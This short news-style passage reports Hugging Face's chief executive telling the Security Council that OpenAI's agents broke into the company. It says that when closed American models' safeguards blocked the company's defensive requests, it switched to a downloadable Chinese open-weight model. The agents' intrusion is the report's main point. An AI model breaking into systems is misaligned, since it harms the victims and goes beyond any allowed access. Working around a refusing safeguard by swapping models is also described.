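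The clearest practical help between the two countries came without diplomacy. Hugging Face's chief executive told the Security Council that when OpenAI's agents broke into the company, it tried to defend itself with closed American models, but their safeguards blocked its requests. It used an open-weight model from the Chinese lab Z.ai instead. Anyone can download such a model, so Hugging Face did not need to ask either government.
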